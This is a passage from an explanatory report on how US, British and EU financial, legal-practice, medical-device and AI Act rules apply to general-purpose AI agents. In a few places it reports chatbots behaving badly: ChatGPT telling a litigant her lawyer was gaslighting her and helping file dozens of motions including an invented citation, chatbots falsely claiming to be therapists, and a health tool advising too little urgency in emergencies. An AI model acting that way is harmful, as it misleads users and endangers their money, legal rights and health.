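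An agent that picks a fund and places the order does more than the wallet, because it both recommends and decides. But a developer that charges a flat subscription and sends every order to a registered broker can still point out that it earns nothing from the trade and never handles the money. Charging a commission on each purchase would weaken that defence considerably.

### Customers' agents in brokerage accounts

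By mid-2026, some American brokerages let customers connect AI agents from other companies to their trading accounts. The customer gives the instructions, the developer supplies the model, and the broker provides the account and carries out the orders. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) links the political reaction with tools Robinhood had recently introduced.

Brokers have stated in their disclosures that they do not control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit these agents, and they warn that an agent may misread instructions or act on outdated information. Such disclaimers are partly a way of avoiding legal duties, but they also fit an existing rule. The SEC's Regulation Best Interest requires a broker to act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation. That duty does not apply when the broker merely carries out a customer's order. If the agent counts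 as the customer's tool, an order it places is treated as the customer's own, and she may be owed neither an adviser's duty of loyalty nor a broker's duty to recommend well.

Other duties apply no matter who had the idea for the trade. The broker must still seek the best terms reasonably available and keep records of the trade. An SEC rule also requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit limits or look like mistakes. Those controls might catch an agent that buys 40,000 shares instead of 40, but they don't check whether the investment is suitable for the user.

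On 23 June 2026, eight Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee published a letter asking SEC Chairman Paul Atkins what protections were in place, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). Their 13 questions included when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker, dealer or investment adviser. They asked whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties, and whether the company behind the agent must act in the user's best interest and disclose its conflicts. They also asked about limits on order size and the risk that agents trained on similar data would all buy or sell at once. Finally, they asked whether the SEC had enough authority or Congress needed to legislate.

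The members wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a personal blog post, reported no public reply as of 13 August, and none had been found by early December. The silence proves little, because an agency doesn't have to answer a letter from members of the minority party.

The closest thing to an answer is a statement Atkins made before the letter, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, that "firms remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". That principle covers a brokerage that builds its own agent. But as elmerdata.ai points out, it is much less clear who has "deployed" an agent that one company built, another admitted to its platform and a customer switched on.

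Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's Division of Investment Management, has invited the industry to help work out whether an agent's output is investment advice and when an AI system might itself need to register, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation Forward Agenda*. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that in October the SEC announced new reviews of brokers under Regulation Best Interest, which will pose little risk to brokers that made no recommendations.

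FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, has kept to its existing rules. Its *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes how member firms use agents and states that it creates no new requirements, since the rules are meant to be technology-neutral. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, FINRA's 2027 oversight report suggests that firms give agents narrow access to their systems, keep them out of trading and payment systems altogether, log what they do and make clear who can shut them down. A broker could follow this advice for its own agents while still letting a customer's agent trade. One possible reason for the difference is that a customer's agent can reach only her account, but she is also less able than a brokerage to notice when the agent goes wrong.

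### Information, advice and arranging in Britain

British law separates three things a general-purpose agent might do when asked about money. Anyone may give generic information, such as how index funds work or whether shares have usually returned more than cash over 20 years. Advising an investor on the merits of buying or selling a *particular* investment is a regulated activity. Arranging deals is also regulated, and includes filling in the application and sending it to the fund platform.

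The advice test has had two versions since 2018. A firm authorised to give advice generally gives regulated advice only when it makes a personal recommendation, which is the line between advice and guidance described earlier. A company without authorisation faces the older, wider test. If it tells an investor that Fund A is a better buy than Fund B, it may be giving regulated advice even if it knows nothing about her circumstances. The Treasury kept the wider test for unauthorised companies to protect consumers.

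Most AI developers are unauthorised, so the wider test applies to them. This strengthens Fatchett's objection to the FCA's view that users of general-purpose AI tools are not receiving regulated advice. If an assistant names and praises particular funds, the FCA's view depends mostly on whether the developer fails the separate requirement of acting "by way of business" or is covered by an exclusion.

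One exclusion resembles the American one for publishers. It covers periodicals and regularly updated information services whose principal purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to lead people into deals. There is an unusually good argument that a general-purpose assistant has neither as its principal purpose. But legislators had newspapers and news services in mind, and a private answer to one person is not much like either.

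Arranging also has an exclusion, for a company that merely provides a way for the parties to a deal to communicate. In its guidance, the FCA says a company loses this exclusion if it adds value beyond that. An agent that chooses the platform, completes the forms and submits the order provides much more than a means of communication.

A company that carries on a regulated activity without authorisation commits a criminal offence, and a licensed firm can lose a contract that came to it through that company. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), an unregulated Spanish company persuaded a man to move his pension to an authorised British provider and invest it in storage units. The Court of Appeal held that the Spanish company had unlawfully advised him and arranged the deal, so he could undo his contract with the British provider even though the provider had not advised him.

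If a court decided that an agent's developer had done the same, a platform that accepted the agent's orders might have to give customers their money back. The court could still enforce the contracts if it thought that fair, and it would consider whether the platform knew the developer was breaking the law. A British platform that opens its accounts to outside agents therefore has a financial reason to find out what they do, regardless of its disclaimers.

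### The Mills Review and the FCA's response

Mills reports that around 26% of British consumers trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, while only about 9% use traditional regulated advice. Trusting a tool isn't the same as acting on what it says, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the market for unregulated advice could soon be bigger than the market for regulated advice.

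Mills thinks the line between advice and guidance stays clear through level 2 of the review's five-level autonomy scale. It becomes complicated at level 3, when the system makes personalised recommendations, and comes under pressure at level 4, when the system prepares transactions for approval. At level 5, AI platforms may become the main gateway to financial services while the companies with influence over consumers fall outside the regulatory perimeter.

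The last two levels are forecasts, but the complaint about level 3 concerns existing products. British rules now let authorised firms offer "targeted support", suggestions designed for groups of consumers with shared characteristics. A general-purpose assistant can tailor suggestions to one person, using whatever she has told it. Regulated firms told the review that they cannot offer similar personal help. The company with the fewest duties can therefore give the most personal recommendation, which is an odd result for rules meant to protect consumers.

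Mills also warns that if developers earn money from these conversations through referral fees, paid placement or preferential routing, they could establish something very like a regulated business outside the regulatory perimeter before the rules adapt. Such revenue would also make it harder for a developer to deny that it was acting by way of business, which may settle part of the legal argument.

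The review's first recommendation is to "secure and adapt" the perimeter. Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026) explains that Mills does not recommend extending the perimeter now. He wants the FCA to complete a study of general-purpose tools within three to six months, or by early January 2027. The study would examine how people use the tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debt, and how the rules on advice, arranging and financial promotions apply to a continuous conversation. The FCA could then amend its guidance, ask the government to change the perimeter or leave things as they are.

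Mills also suggests options short of full authorisation. The most relevant is the Designated Activities Regime, which lets the Treasury bring a specific activity under regulation without requiring everyone who carries it out to become an authorised firm.

Trade bodies for existing firms welcomed this. Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, said that reconsidering the perimeter could help maintain "a level playing field for regulated firms", according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. PIMFA's members would gain if their new competitors had to follow the same rules, though that doesn't make her point wrong.

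When the review was published in July, the FCA's chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and praised the regulator's existing approach but did not commit it to the perimeter study. The FCA promised to publish a paper later that year on good and poor practice in the use of AI. Its November warning that some agentic products may need authorisation applies the current perimeter, and no decision to change that perimeter had become public by early December.

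### The EU tests, and agents that pay

EU law defines investment advice more narrowly than Britain does for unauthorised companies. Under the MiFID II directive, advice is a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument, such as a fund. The recommendation must concern a particular instrument, and the adviser must either present it as suitable for the client or base it on the client's circumstances. Recommendations issued exclusively to the public don't count. An agent that names a fund after a user describes her savings, debts and plans meets this definition fairly easily. Passing her order to a broker can be a second regulated service, the reception and transmission of orders. The developer's remaining argument would be that investment services are not its regular business.

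The payment initiation service, a category in the EU's second Payment Services Directive, seems to fit agents well. Such a service starts a payment, at the user's request, from an account she holds with another provider. The company providing the service needs authorisation even though it never holds the money. The directive exempts technical suppliers to payment firms, but not if they initiate payments themselves. Britain kept much the same rules after leaving the EU.

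A developer whose agent connects to a bank and sends payment orders looks like a payment initiation service. An agent that clicks "pay" inside the user's own banking app or types her card number into a shop's checkout is harder to classify. The developer would argue that the user is paying and the agent is only operating the screen for her. Perplexity made a similar argument about shopping on Amazon.

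The rules on approving a payment restrict agents more than the licensing rules do. For most online payments, an EU bank must check two independent factors, such as a PIN and possession of a phone, and tie the approval to a specific amount and payee. A user who asks an agent to put her money to better use does not yet know the amount or the payee, so she has to come back and approve the transfer once the agent has chosen them. Some payments are exempt, for example because they are very small or because she has already put the payee on a trusted list. In effect, the law keeps most large payments at level 4 of the Mills scale.

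Refunds also depend on authorisation. If the user did not authorise a payment, her EU bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day, and she bears no more than €50 of the loss unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The directive allows her to consent to a series of payments in advance. If she permitted an agent to spend up to €200, she has a strong claim if it spent €2,000, but probably none if it spent €200 on the wrong thing, because she authorised that payment.

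American consumers have less protection. Federal rules on electronic transfers do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave her card or login details to the person who made it, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If software doesn't count as a person, the transfer is presumably the consumer's own act, which leaves her no better off.

Payment companies are trying to build safeguards that the law does not provide. Mills describes digital tokens that identify the agent, along with spending controls and records that link each transaction to the user's consent. The user would approve a mandate with limits in advance and could revoke it. Mills recommends that the FCA help develop a trusted protocol for agents, partly because liability becomes harder to assign once a person no longer approves each payment.

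### Where £20,000 crosses the line

The running example shows how uneven these boundaries are. In this version, the agent comes from a general-purpose developer with no financial licence and decides that the user's £20,000 should go into a fund. The American column covers the same request in dollars.

| Step | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for places to put the money | No boundary | No boundary | No boundary |
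| Compares funds | Outside the adviser category if the list is neutral | Advice if it comments on a particular fund's merits | Outside the advice category unless tailored to the user |
| Recommends one fund for this user | Probably crosses the adviser boundary | Crosses the advice boundary if by way of business | Crosses the advice boundary if this is part of a regular business |
| Opens an account with a fund platform | A sign of broking, but weak alone | Probably arranging, if it leads to the purchase | Usually part of the platform's own service |
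| Moves the money from the bank | Usually no licence if the developer never holds the money | Payment initiation if the agent sends the order to the bank | Payment initiation if the agent sends the order to the bank |
| Places the order for the fund | Broker boundary, especially if the developer earns commission | Arranging deals | Reception and transmission of orders |

In the EU and the United States, the agent first clearly crosses a regulatory boundary when it makes a recommendation, even though it has only written a sentence by then. In Britain, it may cross one a step earlier. If the agent had chosen a better savings account instead, the advice and broking boundaries would largely disappear in all three places, but the payment boundary would remain in Britain and the EU.

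### Registering developers or relying on existing firms

The argument for leaving developers unregistered is that a licensed firm already handles every trade and transfer in the example. The bank and the platform have checked the customer's identity. They can cap payments, suspend an agent's access and pay compensation, and regulators already inspect them. Licensing the developer would add a second set of duties covering the same £20,000. It would also do nothing about a user who runs an open-weight model on her own computer and connects it to her account, since there may be no company behind her agent to license.

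Registration could also reduce access to help. A developer that had to meet an adviser's duties for every user might block questions about investing. People who can't afford an adviser would lose the most, and Mills regards their lack of access as one of the main problems that AI could solve. But that benefit depends on the quality of the answers. Greg Davies of the consultancy Oxford Risk told International Adviser that the gap in advice won't close by "giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot".

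Relying on existing firms is a problem because they can't see enough. A platform that receives an order for £20,000 of a fund can't tell from the order that the user told the agent she needs the money for a house deposit next spring, or that the agent invented the fund's past returns. It also can't tell whether the fund's manager paid the agent's developer for the recommendation. The Schwab case concerned a conflict of interest inside a registered adviser, where the SEC could inspect the records and order repayment. A similar conflict at an unregistered developer could go unnoticed for years.

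Registration would not solve everything that worried the members of Congress. An adviser owes duties to each client, and those duties would do little to stop agents at several brokers from selling the same share at the same moment. The SEC would need data from across the market to detect this, an approach closer to the system-wide supervision Mills recommends.

The case for registration is strongest for developers that earn money from the products their agents recommend, and for those that build agents specifically to choose and carry out trades. Their business is very different from publishing, and they are the most likely to have the conflicts of interest that adviser law targets. The case is weaker for a developer whose assistant occasionally names a fund and can't act on the suggestion. Lighter duties tied to the recommendation, such as disclosing any payment received for it, would fit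 that developer better than a full licence.

Brokers and platforms choose whether to admit outside agents, so they could require each agent to have a spending cap, an activity log and an off switch before connecting it. They can do this even if no one has decided who legally counts as the adviser.

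## Legal and medical help: licensed professions and medical devices

The last step in the running example is a claim letter to the user's old bank. In most American states, only a licensed lawyer may write that letter for her if writing it means working out what the law entitles her to. States similarly reserve diagnosis and treatment for licensed clinicians. Medical products are regulated separately, and a company may need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling one intended to diagnose or treat disease.

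A general-purpose agent fits awkwardly under both professional licensing and medical device rules. It can't hold a licence, and its developer can say that it isn't meant specifically for medicine.

### Applying the law to one person's facts

Each state has its own definition of the practice of law, but courts commonly ask whether someone has applied legal knowledge to a particular person's circumstances. Selling a textbook or a blank form doesn't meet that test. In 1967 New York's highest court let Norman Dacey keep selling *How to Avoid Probate!*, a book of forms and instructions, because he gave every reader the same text and advised none personally. In *Florida Bar v. Brumbaugh* (1978), Florida's Supreme Court allowed the owner of a secretarial service to sell divorce forms and type in what her customers had written, but not to tell them which remedy to seek or how best to complete the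 forms.

Courts applied this test to software before chatbots became common. *In re Reynoso* (2007) concerned a website that prepared bankruptcy papers. Customers typed in their details, and the program selected which belongings to claim as exempt from creditors and supplied the legal grounds. The Ninth Circuit held that the seller had practised law without a licence. In 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice was more lenient towards a program that assembled contracts from multiple-choice answers. It compared the program to a book of forms, because the designers had worked out the possible clauses in advance for typical situations.

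An agent that drafts a claim from a user's bank statements is closer to the bankruptcy program, because nobody wrote the text in advance and all of it is about that user.

English law is less restrictive about the same letter. It reserves only a few activities for authorised people, such as conducting litigation and appearing in court, and anyone may give ordinary legal advice. But a company that pursues claims against financial firms as a business may need FCA authorisation as a claims-management firm.

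| Version of the claim letter | Most American states | England |
|---|---|---|
| The user copies a template from a website | Not legal practice | Unrestricted |
| The agent types up what the user dictates | Not legal practice | Unrestricted |
| The agent reads her statements, picks the legal grounds and drafts the letter | Legal practice if a person did it for her | Open to non-lawyers, but may need claims-management authorisation |
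| The agent files the claim in court and runs the case | Legal practice if a person did it for her | Reserved for authorised people |

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

The American column is worded "if a person did it" because courts have not decided whether the rule applies to a chatbot's developer. One of the first cases to raise the question began in March 2026, when the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago. The details of the case come from Nippon's allegations, which no court has yet tested.

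Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability benefits claim with Nippon in January 2024 and signed a release. A year later, her lawyer told her she could not reopen the case. She gave ChatGPT their correspondence and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and its answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and represented herself. With ChatGPT's help, she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, according to the ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. She brought a new lawsuit when the judge refused to reopen the old one. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, reports that she made more than 60 filings in total and that they included an invented citation.

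Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, aiding an abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence. Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law* reports that Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages.

OpenAI asked the judge in May to dismiss the case. It argued that ChatGPT "is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill, and that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool (RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). Kalish objects that OpenAI is inconsistent, because it praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice while describing it as a mere predictor of words. These positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a textbook also helps people in court without knowing any law. The comparison is limited,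 however, because ChatGPT, unlike a textbook, writes motions about the user's own case.

The fact that ChatGPT isn't a person also does little to settle whether OpenAI, the defendant, is responsible. In *Reynoso* the judges held the seller responsible for what its program did. That precedent doesn't bind an Illinois case, though, and the seller in *Reynoso* had advertised its software as a legal expert. Similarly, Nippon's complaint claims that Dela Torre came to see ChatGPT as a possible lawyer partly because OpenAI had advertised that it could pass the bar exam, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*. *Designed to Cross* proposes treating the case as one about a badly designed product. The court then wouldn't have to decide whether software can practise law, but Nippon's loss is mostly legal fees, and American product liability law seldom covers purely financial harm.

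Nippon has made its own case harder in two ways. First, it sued under Illinois's nineteenth-century statute against unlicensed people practising law, although Kalish calls the state's 1917 statute against corporations practising law the obvious fit. Second, Nippon is an odd plaintiff under either statute. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court said the licensing rule protected clients from the "unskillfulness of pretenders", but Dela Torre is the one who lost her lawyers, and she isn't suing. A judge could reasonably conclude that she practised law for herself, which is legal, and that the remedy for hopeless motions is to penalise the litigant who files them. No ruling on OpenAI's request had become public by early December.

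### Chatbots that pose as professionals

State legislators have begun to write rules specifically for chatbots, some about the title a chatbot uses and others about the work it does.

California's law, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using terms or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is providing the care. William Agnew of Carnegie Mellon University told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. Illinois went further in August 2025 by prohibiting anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, regardless of how the chatbot is described.

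New York's Senate Bill S7263 has a title about impersonation, but its text restricts the work a chatbot may do. Its sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), defends it in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* with the example of a chatbot that tells you it is a doctor and then gives harmful advice. But the wording that the law firm Dechert quotes would bar a chatbot from giving "any substantive response, information, or advice" or taking "any action" that licensing laws already forbid to unlicensed people. The bill would let people harmed by a chatbot sue whoever deployed it. An opinion article, Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), argues that the bill reaches far beyond the real problem of fake lawyers with fabricated bar numbers. Clark (2026), in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, reports that the Consumer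 Technology Association, an industry group, says the bill would stop chatbots from giving basic information.

The critics are right that the bill does more than its title suggests. Whether that is a fault depends on what the bill is meant to prevent. The agent never said it was a lawyer, so a ban on false titles would not affect the claim letter. A ban on unlicensed work could stop the agent from drafting the letter, and the words "any action" could also stop it from filing the claim. That ban would also carry over every uncertainty in the existing definition of legal practice, which courts developed for people such as Brumbaugh.

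Senators amended the bill in May, and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) now defines the professions it covers. The bill returned to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June without becoming law, according to LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

### When software is a medical device

Suppose the same user asks her agent about a persistent cough. American device law covers a product "intended for use in the diagnosis" of disease, or in its cure, treatment or prevention. Two programs with identical code can therefore have different legal status if one company sells its program to detect pneumonia and the other sells its program as a general assistant.

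A company's description of its product isn't conclusive. The FDA looks for the maker's objective intent, and its evidence can include the product's design and distribution as well as its advertising. There is dispute over how much it matters that the company knows how people use the product. An older analysis in the National Law Review concludes that such knowledge isn't enough, and that the FDA could not regulate a general chatbot unless the company promoted or encouraged medical use. The FDA's regulation does limit the role of such knowledge, but the limit is written for devices that the agency has already authorised or exempted and that health professionals use in some new way. It doesn't directly cover a product that the FDA has neither authorised nor exempted and that patients use on their own.

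The law also excludes some software from the definition of a device. Programs that only encourage a healthy lifestyle are outside it. So is some "clinical decision support", software that helps clinicians choose a test or treatment. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 6 January and replaced with a revised version on 29 January, explains four conditions for this second exclusion:

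- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or a sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a published guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions with recommendations and does not replace her judgement.
- It lets her check the basis for a recommendation herself, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

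Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because the doctor has no time to check its output. The FDA cites automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too much, which gets worse under time pressure. The 2026 version is more lenient about software that gives one answer instead of a list. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

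Under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Congress limited the exclusion to professionals, which makes sense given the fourth condition. A doctor who reads "consider this antibiotic" can check it against the guidelines and the patient's allergies, but most patients can't.

| What the maker intends the software to do | For a doctor | For a patient |
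|---|---|---|
| Suggest ways to sleep better | Not a device | Not a device |
| List asthma treatments that suit a medical record | Not a device, if the doctor can check the basis | Device, though the FDA may choose not to enforce the rules |
| Judge whether a photographed mole looks cancerous | Device | Device |

A phone photograph counts as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if nobody took it for that purpose. General-purpose assistants accept photographs and will comment on a mole if asked. The table would classify these assistants as devices for every kind of user, but it applies only to uses that the maker intends.

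### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI came close to that boundary in January 2026 when it launched ChatGPT Health, which uses medical records that people upload. OpenAI says the product can help them understand test results and prepare for appointments, but is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) that the disclaimer should not keep the product from counting as a medical device. They reason that people will obviously use it to avoid paying for a doctor, and that if OpenAI doesn't build safeguards against that use, the lack of safeguards is part of the design, which is evidence of intent.

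That argument is too broad, because it would also apply to a search engine, which has no safeguards against self-diagnosis either. The features that OpenAI built support a better argument. The company asks for users' medical records and offers to explain their test results, so it is inviting health questions rather than merely receiving them. Explaining what potassium does in the body is education, but telling this user that her potassium is low and that her blood-pressure tablets may be the cause is very close to the patient support that the FDA's guidance calls a device function. The product's status may depend on which of those answers it is designed to give.

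The FDA has shown little interest in regulating general-purpose chatbots. On the day of the January guidance, then-commissioner Marty Makary said that software "simply providing information" doesn't need FDA regulation as long as companies don't market it as medical-grade, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The agency also revised its policy on wellness products that day but kept its practice of not regulating low-risk ones, according to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026). In September, MedTech Dive described commercial chatbots as outside the FDA's purview.

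Therapy chatbots raise the same problem. Reason (2025) argues that they clearly aren't devices, because they offer coping skills and mindfulness exercises without claiming to treat a specific condition. This argument is fair for an app that plays recorded breathing exercises, but less convincing for a chatbot that responds to one person's account of her depression every night, even if its marketing never mentions depression. RAPS reported that when the FDA asked its outside advisers about a hypothetical chatbot that *did* claim to treat depression, they hesitated to recommend it for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight.

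### The FDA's plans for agents

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It ranks a function's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. An agent that explains a prescription would rank low on the first scale, and one that changes the dose would rank high.

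The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices does not explain when such software counts as a device, which is the most important question for a general-purpose agent. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out this omission. The FDA writes that some agentic systems may not be subject to device regulation and others could qualify, depending on what they do. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* also stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments, and Covington thinks formal guidance could take years.

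One idea in the paper, a "competency-based" evaluation, would bring the two forms of control closer together. The FDA is considering it because the agency can't test every answer a generative system might give. The idea is inspired by the way clinicians sit exams and work under supervision before they practise alone, and it seems sensible for a system with unlimited outputs. But in the United States the states license doctors and the FDA clears products, and Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

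The FDA has little experience with generative AI devices. A spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none enabled by generative AI. However, IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device* (2026), a vendor's page, reports that the agency cleared diabetes software from UpDoc in December 2025. The two accounts may rest on different definitions of "generative".

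### Devices in the EU and Britain

In European law, too, whether a product is a medical device depends on the manufacturer's purpose. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Brain Products* (2012) that equipment for recording brain activity is not a medical device if its manufacturer doesn't intend it for medical use. That ruling would help a developer with a clear disclaimer.

European law, however, treats software for doctors less favourably than US law does. In *Snitem* (2017), the same court held that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions and excessive doses. The FDA's guidance lists drug-interaction alerts for clinicians as an example of software that need not be a device. European law has no equivalent exclusion for advice that a doctor can check, and most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an outside assessment before sale.

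Britain's medicines and devices regulator said in 2023 that a language model with only general purposes, whose developer makes no medical claims, is unlikely to be a medical device, but that one adapted for a medical purpose probably is. A health section inside a general assistant falls somewhere between these two cases. OpenAI left Britain and the European Economic Area out of ChatGPT Health's initial launch.

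### Access and protection

Many people who ask a chatbot for legal or medical help have nobody else to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough help with 92% of their serious civil legal problems. Kalish cites two studies that detected AI-written text in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. If a rule stopped AI from helping these people, most of them would write their own filings instead of hiring someone.

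*Health AI Exposes Regulatory Rot at the FDA*, from the advocacy group Free the People, makes a similar case for medicine. It argues that AI already diagnoses better than most doctors and that rules based on intent discourage companies from openly offering it for diagnosis.

However, test scores are only part of the evidence, because patients have to describe their symptoms and interpret the answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Working alone, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group that used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and often failed to pick the right suggestion from several. Developers have since replaced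 those models with much stronger ones, so the scores are out of date. A better model could ask better questions, but it would still depend on what the user tells it.

A 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* tested ChatGPT Health on scenarios written by doctors. The tool advised too little urgency in 52% of the emergencies, for example by suggesting an appointment within a day or two to someone who needed to go to a hospital immediately. Because the cases were invented, the study doesn't show how many real patients were harmed. A Florida pastor alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

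Results are better when a clinician is present. In a 2025 study at Kenyan clinics, which OpenAI helped run, clinicians with an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without. That supports the American distinction between software for professionals and software for patients, although it doesn't help a patient who can't reach a clinic.

Licensed professionals offer confidentiality as well as competence. A client's conversations with her lawyer are normally confidential even in court. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, a federal judge in New York held that a fraud defendant's exchanges with Anthropic's Claude about his case were not confidential, partly because Claude isn't a lawyer. But the same month, a federal judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over her ChatGPT material, relying on a separate rule that protects preparation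 for a lawsuit. Health records also lose some protection when patients upload them to a consumer app, because the main American medical privacy law binds hospitals and insurers but generally not such apps.

Lawyers' clients and chatbot users also have different forms of redress. A client can sue a bad lawyer for malpractice or complain to a disciplinary body that can end the lawyer's career, while a chatbot user has the developer's terms of service and the uncertain claims for defective products and false statements described earlier.

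### Permission with conditions

A few authorities now let software do professional work under conditions. The oldest and weakest example comes from Texas. In 1999 a federal judge there held that *Quicken Family Lawyer*, a program that produced wills and other documents, amounted to unlicensed legal practice. Within months the state legislature exempted software that carries a clear warning that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. That exemption could plausibly cover a chatbot, but a warning does not make the chatbot competent, protect users' confidentiality or give them redress.

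England's solicitors' regulator asked for more when it authorised Garfield, the first law firm there to provide its services through AI, in May 2025. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, starting with a letter similar to the one in the running example. The client approves each step, and the system does not propose case law because the risk of invented citations is particularly high there. The firm's solicitors remain accountable for its work, and it must carry insurance.

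In January 2026 Utah announced a comparable trial in medicine. An AI system from Doctronic can renew certain routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the company carries malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The state's permission doesn't settle whether the software is also a medical device under federal law.

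In both cases the regulator knew what the software would do before permitting it. The regulator could examine debt letters or repeat prescriptions, set a limit and name who would pay for mistakes. The developer of a general-purpose agent would struggle to describe the agent's work so narrowly.

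## The EU AI Act: intended purpose when a system has no single purpose

The EU's AI Act relies on a narrow description of this kind. Legislators wrote the Act for AI but tied its main duties to the old product-safety test of what the maker says a product is for. A company that sells software for marking exams can state its purpose in one line, but the developer of a general-purpose agent has to answer "almost anything". When the Act came into force in August 2024, it was unclear whether that answer put an agent in the high-risk tier, where those duties apply. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would put the agent in that tier unless its developer clearly rules out the high-risk uses.

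### Agents as AI systems

The Act doesn't define "agent", but its definition of "AI system" covers almost any agent. Nannini and colleagues explain that the definition's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" covers both an agent that asks before every action and one that never asks. An agent that remembers earlier tasks shows "adaptiveness", which the definition allows but doesn't require.

According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, preliminary views from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, raised the question of whether agents always meet the Act's definition of an AI system. The most likely exceptions are products that are called agents but only follow fixed rules, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. An agent built on a language model plainly meets that requirement.

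In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, again without a definition. The words appear in a list of codes that testing bodies use to state which technologies they can assess. The list puts agentic AI among emerging technologies "not covered by other codes", but another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, which include most agents, so it is unclear which code applies to them.

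An agent usually contains two things that the Act regulates separately. One is the general-purpose model, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The other is the system, which combines the model with its interface, tools and instructions. The model's developer has duties whatever people use the model for, and heavier ones if the model poses "systemic risk". This class covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and any others the Commission designates. The duties that apply to the system depend mostly on its purpose.

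### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 in two ways. The first applies to regulated products, such as medical devices, and their safety components, but only if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second, which matters more for general-purpose agents, applies to the uses listed in Annex III. Its eight areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. Only the specific uses listed within each area count, unless the Commission formally amends the list.

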